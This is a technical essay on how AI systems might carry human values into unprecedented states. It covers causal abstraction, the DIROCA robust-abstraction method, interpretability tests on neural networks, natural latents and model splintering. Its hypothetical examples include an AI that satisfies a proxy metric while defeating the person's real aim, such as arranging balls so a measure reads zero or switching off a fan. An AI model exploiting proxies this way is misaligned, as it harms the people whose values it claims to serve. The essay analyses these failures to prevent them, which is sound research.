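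As with the staircase lamp, a failed law does little harm if τ is right. If someone wants white balls, an AI that predicts each ball correctly will get the right answer in every example above. A government that dislikes unemployment and inflation for their own sake can dislike them just as much after the Phillips curve has shifted.

But suppose the person wants the ring to look grey from a distance, and has always judged this by whether D is near 0. An AI could put 500 white balls on one side and 500 black balls on the other. D would be exactly 0 and, in a ring with few marks, would stay close to 0 for a while, as the law predicts. The person would see a ring that is half white and half black, but this wouldn't show up in the error measures, just as the uneven room didn't when τ used the mean.

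## Experiments on learned abstractions when conditions shift

So far we have assumed that somebody supplies the map τ. An AI or its builders would probably have to learn it from data, and most learning methods rely on a single distribution over contexts. They collect samples from both models under each intervention, then look for the τ that makes the translated low-level samples best fit the high-level ones. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras argue that all earlier learning methods work this way, including one of their own and the neural networks that Xia and Bareinboim applied to restaurant dishes.

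Felekis and colleagues propose a compromise between requiring an abstraction to hold for one distribution and for all distributions. Their robust abstraction has to hold, exactly or within some error, for every distribution in a limited set. The Kac ring suggested a set in which only the density of marks varied, whereas theirs contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the data.

### A ball around the data

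They measure this distance by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The 2-Wasserstein distance is

W₂(P, Q) = min √(average of |x − y|²),

where x has distribution P, y has distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The distributions within distance ε of P form a Wasserstein ball of radius ε.

Moving a share m of a distribution's probability by a distance D gives a new distribution about D√m from the original. One of the paper's experiments uses a ball of radius 0.55 around the original. Moving 10% of the probability by 1 gives a distribution inside the ball, at a distance of 0.32, but moving all of it by 1 gives one outside.

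In the heated room, every past record has S = 0. A ball of radius 0.55 around these records includes distributions in which the air is uneven (S = 1) on up to 30% of days, since 0.55² is about 0.30. This improves on an exact transformation, which ignores uneven rooms. But if the AI turns off the fan for good, S = 1 becomes certain, and that distribution is outside the ball.

Agreement over the ball can still tell us something about a single new context. Suppose the average error is at most e for every distribution in the ball, and a context lies within distance D of all the data, where D is at least ε. Some distribution in the ball gives this context probability ε²/D², so the error in that context is at most e·D²/ε². With e = 0.02 and ε = 0.55, the bound is 0.07 at distance 1 and 1.65 at distance 5. If errors can't exceed 1, the second bound is useless. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

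The distances also depend on units. If we record uneven mixing as 0 or 100 percent instead of 0 or 1, a ball of the same radius allows uneven air on only 0.003% of days. Increasing the radius never adds a background variable that the model lacks, such as the unknown gas mentioned earlier.

### How the method learns a map

The method, called DIROCA, needs the causal graph of each model and the intervention map ω. It assumes that every variable equals some function of its causes plus its own independent noise. The map τ must be linear, so it is a matrix T that multiplies the low-level state. The main version works as follows:

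1. Predict each variable from its causes, using known equations or ones estimated from data. Subtract the prediction from the observed value to get the noise, U.
2. For each allowed intervention i, calculate the predicted part of every variable, D, in both models. Add the noise from step 1 to get samples.
3. Apply T to the low-level samples and subtract the high-level ones. The result is the mismatch, Z_i = T(D_L + U_L) − (D_H + U_H).
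4. Change the noise in both models to make the mismatch worse. The changes, Θ_L and Θ_H, must stay within budgets r_L = ε_L√N and r_H = ε_H√N, where N is the number of samples and each ε is the radius of a ball.
5. Adjust T to reduce the mismatch under the changed noise. Alternate between adjusting T and the noise until the error settles.

In the experiments, each round made five adjustments to T and two to the noise. The whole procedure aims to solve

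min over T of the max over Θ_L and Θ_H of the average over i of ‖Z_i + TΘ_L − Θ_H‖².

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound on the worst error of any T:

average over i of (r_H + ‖Z_i‖ + r_L‖T‖₂)²,

where ‖T‖₂ is the largest factor by which T can lengthen a vector. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, since changing the high-level noise adds at most r_H to the mismatch and changing the low-level noise adds at most r_L‖T‖₂. For instance, suppose the root-mean-square mismatch per sample is 0.5 under every intervention, both radii are 0.1, and T never lengthens a vector. The mismatch can then rise to at most 0.7.

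This bound covers less than it seems to, because Step 4 changes the noise but keeps the predicted parts D fixed. A real change in one variable's noise would also affect the variables it causes. If an effect is ten times its cause, moving the cause by 0.1 should move the effect by 1, but the general formula leaves the effect unchanged. The bound therefore describes measurement errors better than new contexts. A separate version for linear models does carry the changes through the equations.

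The paper also offers a way to choose the radius. Theorem 4.1 shows that the true distribution probably lies within a certain distance of the sampled one. For more than two variables, this distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 times as many samples.

But the theorem concerns sampling error under one fixed set of conditions. As we collect more records of evenly heated rooms, the recommended ball shrinks towards the distribution that produced them, even if the AI is about to turn off the fan.

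### A larger ball does not lead to uniformity

Felekis and colleagues say their framework approaches an exact transformation as the radius goes to zero and a uniform one as the radius goes to infinity. The second claim is wrong because it relies on the overstated account of uniformity mentioned earlier.

Their Definition 3.1 requires the two models to match for every pair of one low-level and one high-level distribution from the two sets, whereas uniformity requires only that each low-level distribution match some high-level one. One low-level distribution can't match two high-level distributions that predict different temperatures. With additive noise, two different noise distributions always predict different outcomes when nobody intervenes, so no map can satisfy the definition exactly if the high-level ball has a positive radius.

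The learning objective also involves a search for the worst pair. Suppose that τ computes the person's temperature as T' = aT1 + bT2 and nobody intervenes. T1 and T2 both equal the heating in every record, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Among these, the robust objective selects the weights with the smallest √(a² + b²), which are a = b = 1/2, so T' is the mean of T1 and T2.

That is a sensible choice if either thermometer might be slightly wrong. But an AI that judges comfort by this T' will turn off the fan, as we saw earlier. The better map, which uses the half farther from 21 degrees, isn't linear, so DIROCA can't learn it from any amount of data. Varying S during training wouldn't help either, because the mean is the only weighted average of the halves that preserves the person's equation, in which heating sets temperature, when S changes.

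Now let the ball grow. Write a = b = s/2, and suppose the root-mean-square heating is 20 degrees. The largest root-mean-square mismatch for s between 0 and 1 is

ε_H + 20(1 − s) + ε_L·s/√2.

If ε_L is below about 28 degrees, the best choice is s = 1, the mean. Above that, the best choice is s = 0, which maps every room to a temperature of zero.

Something similar happens with any number of variables. Let c be the largest root-mean-square length of the high-level samples under any intervention. The adversarial changes can always raise the root-mean-square mismatch to at least ε_H + ε_L‖T‖₂, while setting T to zero keeps it at or below ε_H + c. The best T must therefore satisfy

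‖T‖₂ ≤ c/ε_L.

As the low-level ball grows, T shrinks towards zero and maps any given set of low-level states closer to a single high-level state. Transferred utility then gives the AI almost no basis for choosing between those low-level states. The published results don't show a complete collapse. In the simulations, radii of 4 and 8 gave nearly identical errors, probably because training stopped before it used the larger radius.

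We could fix the objective by letting the high-level distribution adapt. For each low-level distribution, we would find the high-level distribution that fits it best, and we would judge T by the largest remaining error. Zero error over all low-level distributions would then mean uniformity. However, this adds a third optimisation inside the other two, and it brings back the bad-luck variable, which can hide a poor model's errors.

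### Tests with added noise

Felekis and colleagues tested DIROCA on simulated and real data:

- In a three-variable simulation, smoking causes tar deposits and tar causes cancer. The high-level model leaves out the tar.
- A lung cancer simulation reduces six variables to three. It has a linear and a nonlinear version.
- The battery data come from two experimental settings in lithium-ion battery manufacturing. The low-level model relates a machine setting to the amount of coating at two places, and the high-level model has a single amount.
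- The coloured digits are images of 3,072 numbers each. The high-level state is a code of 64 numbers that another neural network had learned.

The main baseline is the same method at radius zero, which fits T to the data without making the noise worse. A second kind of baseline first averages over the interventions. A third, Abs-LiNGAM, has two variants and fits T by least squares to observations alone.

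To test the maps under shift, the researchers added random noise to both sets of test data. They describe this as contaminating a fraction α of the samples, but their formula is

(1 − α)X + α(X + noise) = X + α·noise,

which adds noise to every sample and uses α to scale it. At α = 1, "full corruption", every sample receives the full noise.

The table gives average errors. Each row has its own scale, so numbers are comparable only within a row. "Best radius" means the radius with the lowest error among those tried, and it can differ between the two columns.

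| Data | No noise: radius zero | No noise: best radius | Full noise: radius zero | Full noise: recommended radius | Full noise: best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, Gaussian version | 1.25 | 1.74 | 6.74 | 11.28 | 2.37 |
| Smoking, sample version | 57.0 | 58.9 | 393.0 | 674.4 | 357.9 |
| Linear lung cancer, Gaussian version | 5.45 | 5.53 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 23.0 |
| Linear lung cancer, sample version | 309.8 | 311.2 | 1,290.7 | 2,928.4 | 981.6 |
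| Nonlinear lung cancer | 16.4 | 9.0 | 877.5 | 808.2 | 121.5 |
| Batteries | 93.5 | 73.1 | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
| Coloured digits | 87.6 | 20.1 | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |

In all four linear simulations, the non-robust method is slightly better without noise, when conditions stay the same, and worse than the best robust one under full noise. However, the recommended radius does worse than radius zero under full noise in three of the four. The large gains depend on choosing the radius by its results on the shifted data, which nobody would have before an unprecedented state occurs.

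The battery results are less clear than the averages suggest because the errors vary widely. Under full noise, the errors are 297.2 ± 167.8 for the recommended radius and 268.4 ± 141.8 for the best radius, compared with 320.2 ± 148.2 for the non-robust method. The paper marks both improvements as significant in paired tests, which can detect a consistent difference despite this much variation because they compare the methods on the same data. Even so, the recommended radius reduces the error by only about 7%.

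The difference is much larger for the coloured digits, but the non-robust error of 22,200.7% is a poor point of comparison because one variant of Abs-LiNGAM scored 470.7%. If these percentages are relative to the squared length of the true code, as is usual, a map that sent every image to zero would score 100%. The recommended radius gives 215.0% under full noise, so its map would do worse than ignoring the image. A radius of 40 would also do worse, at 132.9%, but a radius of 8 would do better, at 60.3%, as would the best radius, 20, at 48.2%.

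The recommended radius for the digits was 61.69, about three times the best one. It is unclear how this number follows from Theorem 4.1, because the constants listed in the appendix give a radius of at most about 3.1.

### Why smaller coefficients help

A short calculation explains much of DIROCA's success under noise. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to every variable in both models, the expected squared error becomes

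error without noise + σ² · (number of high-level variables + sum of the squared coefficients in T).

This applies to the tests scored by squared error but not to the Gaussian versions. The second term doesn't depend on the causal equations, so among maps that fit equally well without noise, the one with the smallest coefficients scores best. A map from 3,072 pixel values may have large coefficients whose effects cancel out on clean images but not when each pixel gets its own noise.

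Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, minimises the error plus a penalty on squared coefficients, and a method scores well on this test by minimising almost exactly the same quantity. The paper doesn't compare DIROCA with ridge regression, so we can't tell how much of DIROCA's gain comes from its model of changing contexts and how much comes from shrinking coefficients, which ridge regression does with less computation.

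Shrinkage may also explain why DIROCA has the lower error without noise in the nonlinear simulation. The paper attributes this result to overfitting by the non-robust method. When the test reused the training noise, the non-robust method's error was 2.42 and DIROCA's error at radius 4 was 13.48. With fresh noise, the non-robust method's error was 16.39 and DIROCA's was 8.98.

But if the low-level and high-level test samples are independent, even a perfect map has a high squared error. For a distribution with variance 1, its average squared error is 2, because its output and the test sample are independent draws, while a map that always returns the mean has an error of 1. In this case, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better abstraction.

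### Rotated digits and changed equations

The camera tests come closer to unfamiliar conditions. The researchers rotated the digits by 30 or 90 degrees and made the images darker or brighter. After a 90-degree rotation, DIROCA's error was 30.7% with the best radius and 106.4% with the recommended one. The best other baseline had an error of 287.9%.

Before scoring a map, however, they corrected its average output to match that of the true codes for the shifted images, to separate errors in T from a constant offset. This correction requires knowing the right answers for the new images, but we are still trying to find the right high-level state for a room at 42 and 0 degrees.

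A rotated digit is also still the same digit, and a dark picture shows the same object as a bright one. τ performs well here if it ignores changes that shouldn't matter. Carrying values into a new state may instead require τ to respond to a change, because uneven heating matters to the person even if the mean temperature stays at 21.

Another test changed the equations themselves. The researchers trained T on linear models, then replaced the linear equations with sine functions, much as somebody might rebuild the ventilation after an AI has learned its map. The results varied:

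- In the Gaussian smoking simulation, the recommended radius reduced the error from 2.96 to 0.40.
- In the sample version of the linear lung cancer simulation, the same procedure for choosing a radius raised it from 338.7 to 500.1. The best radius gave 327.4, which is 3% lower than the non-robust method.

The paper explains that when an equation is wrong, the difference between the true and predicted values acts like extra noise in the learned model, so training against changes in noise can protect against small errors in the equations. A person's model that omits the mixing of air has a larger error, since it predicts 21 degrees in a half that is at 42.

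### Lost detail and familiar mixtures

Xia and Bareinboim's work on lossy representations suggests another way to limit the set of distributions. Their projected abstraction adds a new exogenous variable to the high-level model to keep the detail that a coarse value loses. In the earlier example of cheap insurance, that variable records which cheap plan the customer has.

"Buy a cheap plan" then means drawing one from the plans that the customer's company usually sells. At the first company, 80% of cheap plans are good and pay 90% of claims, while the rest pay 10%. A claim therefore succeeds with probability

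0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

At the second company, where the proportions are reversed, the probability is 0.26. The company affects claims even after we fix the plan type as "cheap", so the high-level causal graph needs an extra arrow from company to claim.

Xia and Bareinboim used coloured digits to test whether the extra arrow matters. A digit influenced an image, the image determined a colour label, and the coarse model recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A neural network trained with the arrow became more accurate with more samples, but one trained without it never learned the right answer. A third network, which used the full images, also improved, but its errors were higher than those of the coarse model with the arrow.

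Keeping the company in the model also makes it robust to one kind of shift. If the second company grows to 90% of the market, the model can reweight the same two numbers to get the 31% mentioned earlier. This works for any mixture of the two companies, including a market where one of them has disappeared. A list of what may change is enough to describe this set of distributions, without a Wasserstein distance. But if the first company stops selling its good cheap plan, the true probability falls to 0.1 while the model still predicts 0.74.

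A second experiment tested unusual combinations of colour and digit. In the training images, colour was correlated with digit, so zeros were typically red and fives cyan. The researchers asked for images generated by intervening to set the digit to zero. These zeros should come in all colours. They also asked what images of fives would have looked like if the digit had been zero, which should give mostly cyan zeros.

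An earlier method handled these requests reasonably well with a representation of 16 numbers, but not with a single binary digit. Xia and Bareinboim's method could produce suitable images even from one binary digit by sampling the missing detail from its usual distribution.

A cyan zero combines a familiar shape with a familiar colour, so the training images contain all the detail needed to generate it. But if we used the same procedure to generate a room with a mean temperature of 21 degrees, it would fill in the two halves from past records and always set both to 21, so it would never produce an uneven room.

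## Tests on trained neural networks outside familiar inputs

If an AI's model of the world is a trained neural network, we can read its equations but not easily understand them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such networks compute their answers, already apply causal abstraction to them. They propose a simple algorithm as the high-level model, treat the network as the low-level model, and test the match by experiment. In some experiments they also check whether a map that fits familiar cases still fits new ones, which is what we need to know about τ.

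### The interchange intervention

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain the standard test in *Causal Abstraction* with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, stores the results as Y1 and Y2, and answers True if they are equal. A network that gives the right answers might not use this algorithm.

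To test whether four particular neurons hold Y1, we need two inputs, a base and a source. The base is triangle–triangle and square–pentagon, for which the answer is False. The source is square–triangle and pentagon–pentagon.

1. Run the network on the source and record the values of the four neurons.
2. Run the network on the base, but hold the four neurons at the recorded values. The later neurons compute as usual.
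3. Make the same swap in the algorithm by taking Y1 from the source and everything else from the base. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm answers True.
4. Check whether the network's answer has also changed to True.

Steps 1 and 2 make up an interchange intervention. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers may apply an invertible map to a whole layer, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map back. Distributed alignment search trains this map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

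Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two answers agree:

accuracy = Σ_i P(i) · [1 if the answers agree after intervention i, otherwise 0].

P is a probability distribution over interventions. Researchers choose P when they decide which base and source inputs to draw and which variables to swap, so the score depends on that choice.

How the inputs are chosen can matter a great deal. Sutter and colleagues used a version of the task in which each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Two random lists are practically never equal, so a network that always answered True would score 100% on purely random inputs. Sutter and colleagues avoided this by making the two lists in each pair match half the time.

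The test is stricter than an exact transformation in one respect, because it compares the two answers for one base input at a time. The person's model of the staircase lamp passes as an exact transformation but would fail this test. If P covered every combination of inputs, a perfect score would mean that the two answers agree in every context, which is close to uniformity. With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, so we could try all 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 words, so for a language model we can only test a sample, and we learn nothing about inputs that P leaves out.

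The map that Geiger and colleagues build has a similar limit. It translates the values of the network's neurons on an input into whatever the algorithm computes on that input, so it has no translation for values that no input produces.

Their hand-built network for the shapes task illustrates the problem with new inputs, although they don't discuss it. The network represents each shape by two numbers. Let x be the distance between the shapes in the first pair and y the distance in the second. The network concludes that exactly one pair matches whenever

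|x − y| > (1 − ε)(x + y),

where ε is a small positive constant. (The formula in the paper assigns this result to the wrong output neuron, which doesn't affect the example.) Any two of the three shapes are between 1.3 and 1.6 apart, so with ε = 0.01 the network passes every possible swap. Now add a fourth shape at a distance of 0.005 from the triangle. If one pair is the triangle and the new shape, and the shapes in the other pair are 1.5 apart, the left side is 1.495 and the right side is about 1.490. The network concludes that one pair matches, though neither does.

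### Simplified networks on new brackets and new languages

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, gave early evidence of this kind of failure in trained networks. They simplified part of a network, rather than using interchange interventions, and checked whether the simplified network still made the same predictions as the original.

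In one experiment, small two-layer language models were trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict which type of bracket closes a pair that opened at least ten positions earlier. They reached perfect accuracy on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect accuracy on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting.

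Friedman and colleagues simplified attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys to set how much each position in a text draws on the others. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which they varied most. With as few as four of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often disagreed on unfamiliar patterns, where the original still did well. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

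Another simplification, which didn't depend on any data, made each position attend only to the key with the highest score. This version matched the original model on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so anyone using it to predict the original's behaviour there would have overestimated its accuracy.

In a second experiment, larger models learned to predict the next character of Java functions. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no clear drop on more deeply nested Java. The largest drop came from simplifying one attention head, a unit that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, the simplified and original models agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages.

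The explanation that Friedman and colleagues suggest also applies to the heated room. A method that keeps the directions with the most variation will discard one that varies little in the sample, even if it is essential on other inputs. In every past record, the two halves of the room have the same temperature. If we reduced T1 and T2 to one dimension in this way, we would keep their mean (up to a scale factor) and discard their difference, which is what matters to the person in an uneven room. Adding unfamiliar inputs to the sample may help, though Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can still be too weakly represented for the simplification to keep it.

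### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues mentioned at the start, that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, poses a problem for uniformity. It assumes that the network solves the task, that each input produces a different internal state at every layer, and that every possible output comes from some internal state. It also makes two milder assumptions, about the number of inputs and the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted map can, in effect, look up which input the network received and replace its internal state with one that yields whatever answer the algorithm requires.

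This match covers every input and every swap built from inputs, so it holds for any distribution P. If we allowed all maps, even a perfect score under every distribution would show only that the network gets the right answers, so requiring agreement in more contexts can't replace restricting the maps.

However, the theorem doesn't show that such a map can be learned from limited data, and the experiments suggest that this is often hard. In the task about pairs, one proposed algorithm stored a copy of the first object and computed the answer from it in a single step. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear map for this algorithm to 1,000 swaps, the map memorised them and scored over 99% on those same swaps. With 1,280,000 swaps, too many to memorise, the fitting didn't find a general rule, and the map never scored above 55%, not much better than guessing.

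Their most informative test for our purposes is in an appendix. In the indirect-object task, a model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and should answer "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. The main experiments tested the map on new sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the sentences used to fit it. These experiments produced the perfect scores on untrained networks mentioned at the start.

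The researchers then fitted maps with one set of names and tested them with another, using a language model with 410 million parameters. On the untrained network, even a complicated map failed with the new names. On the trained network, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and a linear map scored reasonably well. The main text includes the failure but omits the success on the trained network. Unlike the scores on familiar names, the scores on new names distinguished the network that had learned the task from the one that hadn't.

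This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison in which the change in inputs was mild. The names were new to the map but probably not to the network, which was trained on a large collection of text. An AI that brings about an unprecedented state may be using its network on inputs unlike any in its training, and then both the network and the map could fail.

Using only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features of a network so that together they imitate the variable in the proposed algorithm. With a more flexible kind of linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network might represent it nonlinearly.

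*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each high-level variable. This matters for transferred utility, because the AI has to read the person's comfort from some part of its own state.

### Internal states that no input produces

A swap can also put a network into an internal state that it never reaches by itself, because the swap can combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. For example, if we take T1 from a day when the whole room was at 30 degrees and T2 from a day when it was at 12, we combine two temperatures that have never occurred together in the room.

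In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that swapping single coordinates between a network's natural states can nearly always produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid the problem, because each coordinate can vary independently within them.

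Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models for three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered states were farther from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. They don't conclude that the earlier findings were wrong. A change does no harm if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and whether it matters depends on what the researchers claim.

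One of their constructed examples shows how such a change can mislead. A small circuit separates two classes, A and B, and gives a positive score only to A. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B state makes the score positive. But in one of the two cases, the whole score comes from a neuron that no natural input of either class activates, so the result doesn't show what the circuit uses to recognise A.

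Grant and colleagues then add a background value v and a third possible answer, C. The altered state gives A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above it. By the paper's numbers, natural states don't give C until v exceeds 1.25, although the text puts this limit at 1. A researcher who tested only values of v near 0 would find nothing wrong. They note that we would have to test every possible context to detect all such hidden changes, which isn't feasible.

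Makelov and colleagues had already warned of a related problem in 2023. They described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap affects the output through a part of the network that normally stays constant. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They also argued that the practical cases came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their maps. Grant and colleagues take a position between these views, treating some unnatural states as harmless and others as misleading.

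Researchers also tried to keep altered states close to natural ones. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained some maps only to make the network give the right answers after swaps, and others to bring each altered state close to the average natural state with the same high-level values. Both methods scored above 99% on the original task, but the average distance from the natural states was 0.032 with the first method and 0.007 with the second.

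The second method also did better on new classes. Grant and colleagues divided the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, fitted a map on one group and tested it on the other. Across 30 fits, the distance from natural states during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. If the fits came from both methods, some other difference between the methods might explain part of this. Still, the result suggests we may be able to predict which of several high-scoring maps will transfer better.

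### From an algorithm to a person's concepts

The studies above relate an algorithm to a network. We could apply the same test to an AI that models the heated room with a network, using the person's model as the algorithm and past records as inputs. If τ computes the person's temperature from T1 and T2 together, each swap copies both values from one evenly heated day to another, so neither the score nor the distance from natural states can distinguish a τ that takes the mean from one that takes the temperature of the farther half. Swapping T1 alone would produce an uneven room, but the person's model has no matching swap.

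Sutter and colleagues added new names to their test, and the algorithm for indirect objects gives the right answer for any names, because only their order matters. But the person's model can be wrong about uneven rooms, so if we added them to our test, a map could score well by reproducing the model's mistakes.

The experiments on networks also depend on a translation of inputs and outputs that the researchers fix before they start. Sutter and colleagues, for example, take the network's answer to be its most probable output and use the map only to locate the steps in between. For an AI's model of the world, nobody has fixed in advance which part stands for a person's comfort. If we leave that open when we search for a map, we can end up with one that redefines comfort to fit the person's equations, as we saw with uniform transformations.

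These tests could still rule out some bad maps. If a map τ for comfort failed when we changed only the people in the room or the colour of its walls, we would have good reason not to use it for a room nobody has ever been in.

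## Arguments about what human values say of unprecedented states

No theorem determines what a person values in a state they never conceived of. In the heated room example, several maps remain after the proofs and experiments, and they fit evenly heated days equally well but give opposite values to the uneven room. Researchers disagree about whether one of these maps is the right one and how an AI could find it. Their answers affect how much agreement between the models we should ask for, and in which contexts.

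### Concepts that different models share

The most hopeful view is that some concepts translate reliably because any good model of the same world contains them. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite this as evidence that minds converge on similar concepts, and prove conditions under which one agent can count on another to share a concept.

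They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability distribution of two observable variables, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables of their own. A latent variable Λ can have two useful properties:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. If we know the bias of a die, for example, one batch of rolls tells us nothing more about the next batch.
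- Redundancy: X1 alone determines Λ, and so does X2 alone. We can tell the colour of a bike from any small patch of a photograph of it.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. A latent variable satisfies mediation if it fully explains how X1 and X2 are related. Suppose Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

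The "if" part holds because Bob's variable must capture everything X1 and X2 have in common. We can read Alice's variable off either observation, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable determines it. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X1 itself as his latent variable, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. Alice's variable must then be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2.

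The result tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

They also give the example of a gas at thermal equilibrium, where widely separated chunks share a temperature and are otherwise independent. Similarly, in the heated room, let the observations be the temperatures of the two halves, and suppose the heating sets the room to each whole number of degrees from 18 to 24 equally often. If the air always mixes, we can read the room's temperature from either half, so temperature is an exact natural latent. With the person as Alice and the AI as Bob, the theorem guarantees that some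 τ exists for it.

However, a variable is a natural latent only relative to a distribution, and the AI can change the distribution by turning off the fan. The table compares three ways to extend "temperature" to uneven rooms. Each cell gives the error in mediation and then the error in redundancy, in bits. (The calculation is new here, and it assumes that the heating doesn't depend on whether the air mixes.)

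| Candidate for "temperature" | Always even | Uneven one day in 1,000 | Uneven half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two halves | 0, 0 | 0.011, 0.003 | 1, 1.40 |
| Half farther from 21 degrees | 0, 0 | 0, 0.002 | 0, 1.06 |
| The shared temperature if the halves are equal, otherwise the label "uneven" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the air always mixes, the three candidates are the same variable, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. When uneven days are rare, all the errors are smaller than the one in Carol's example. The difference becomes obvious only when uneven days are common, and the natural latent is then the candidate that labels uneven rooms "uneven" instead of giving them a temperature. The person's utility function has no number for that label, so an AI using this variable would at least have a reason to ask the person.

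This candidate is a natural latent no matter how often the air is uneven. We could therefore require a concept to be natural under every distribution in a set, which would rule out the mean. But the theorem also requires the person and the AI to agree on each distribution, and a person who expects uneven rooms half the time already has a model that includes them. The result is also fragile, because it fails if the heating can range from 10 to 30 degrees. A reading of 20 in the warmer half could then come from an even room at 20 or an uneven one at 10, so a mixture of even and uneven days would have no exact natural latent.

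If the AI turns the fan off permanently, one half is always at 0 degrees and gives no information about the other, so the only natural latent over the two halves is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observations, so the person and the AI could still use other rooms, where the air mixes, to establish the meaning of "temperature". They could also divide each half into smaller chunks and find a separate natural latent for each half. This gives the correct pair of temperatures, 42 and 0, but the person still has to decide how to value that pair.

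In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) expects that most human concepts will translate into a powerful AI's model. He gives a probability of about 10–20% to the opposing view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that an AI may well have a concept of electrons, but that he expects much larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, including human values. On this view, an AI might understand a room's temperature perfectly and have no concept of comfort.

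Another commenter answered that anything that predicts people well needs to represent their values, because people act on them. This is convincing for ordinary rooms, where people who feel cold turn up the heating, but less so for a state in which nobody has ever acted, because a wrong idea of comfort would not yet have led to a wrong prediction.

### Concepts that come apart

Armstrong, who connected ontological crises to unfamiliar environments, starts from cases where translation becomes ambiguous, which he calls model splintering. His *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A better model may describe the old environments in more detail and add new ones. If a map q sends the detailed environments to the old ones, the old reward function carries over through q, just as the person's utility carries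 over through τ. But q covers only the environments that correspond to old ones, and many reward functions agree on those environments but differ on the rest. The reward splinters if at least two simple and natural candidates differ on the new environments.

The simplicity requirement is essential. Suppose somebody has rewarded an AI for counting red objects, and a new red object appears. "Count red objects" and "count red objects except this one" both fit the past rewards, so without a preference for simple rules, every new object would splinter the reward. Armstrong does not exactly define a simple or natural rule, and he treats splintering as a matter of degree.

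In the room, "temperature" splinters into the mean and the temperature of the half farther from 21 degrees as soon as the AI's model allows uneven air. An AI that improves its model in stages could miss this. Suppose it first adds a sensor that reports the mean, and learns to read the person's "temperature" from that sensor. When it later learns about the two halves, the mean will seem the only natural way to extend the concept. Armstrong proposes comparing each new model with the original training cases rather than with the last translation. Both candidates fit the original cases, so this comparison reveals the ambiguity.

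Armstrong calls the next step concept extrapolation. His *Concept extrapolation key posts* describes it as the skill of safely extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a more general one, which may be so extreme that the original concept hardly makes sense. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that there is sometimes one clear extension and sometimes several. He also said that visiting a slightly different place and discovering new physics are on the same continuum.

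An AI that finds several candidates can ask a person to choose, or it can act cautiously by assigning each outcome its lowest value under any natural candidate. With the numbers used earlier, the lowest value is 5 with the fan running and −1 with it off, so the cautious AI leaves the fan on even if it doesn't know which candidate is right.

Caution works even with the linear maps that led DIROCA to choose the mean, because the harm came from choosing a single map too early. One of the weighted averages that fit the records puts all its weight on the hot half, so an AI that considered all of them would notice that some rate the uneven room as uncomfortable.

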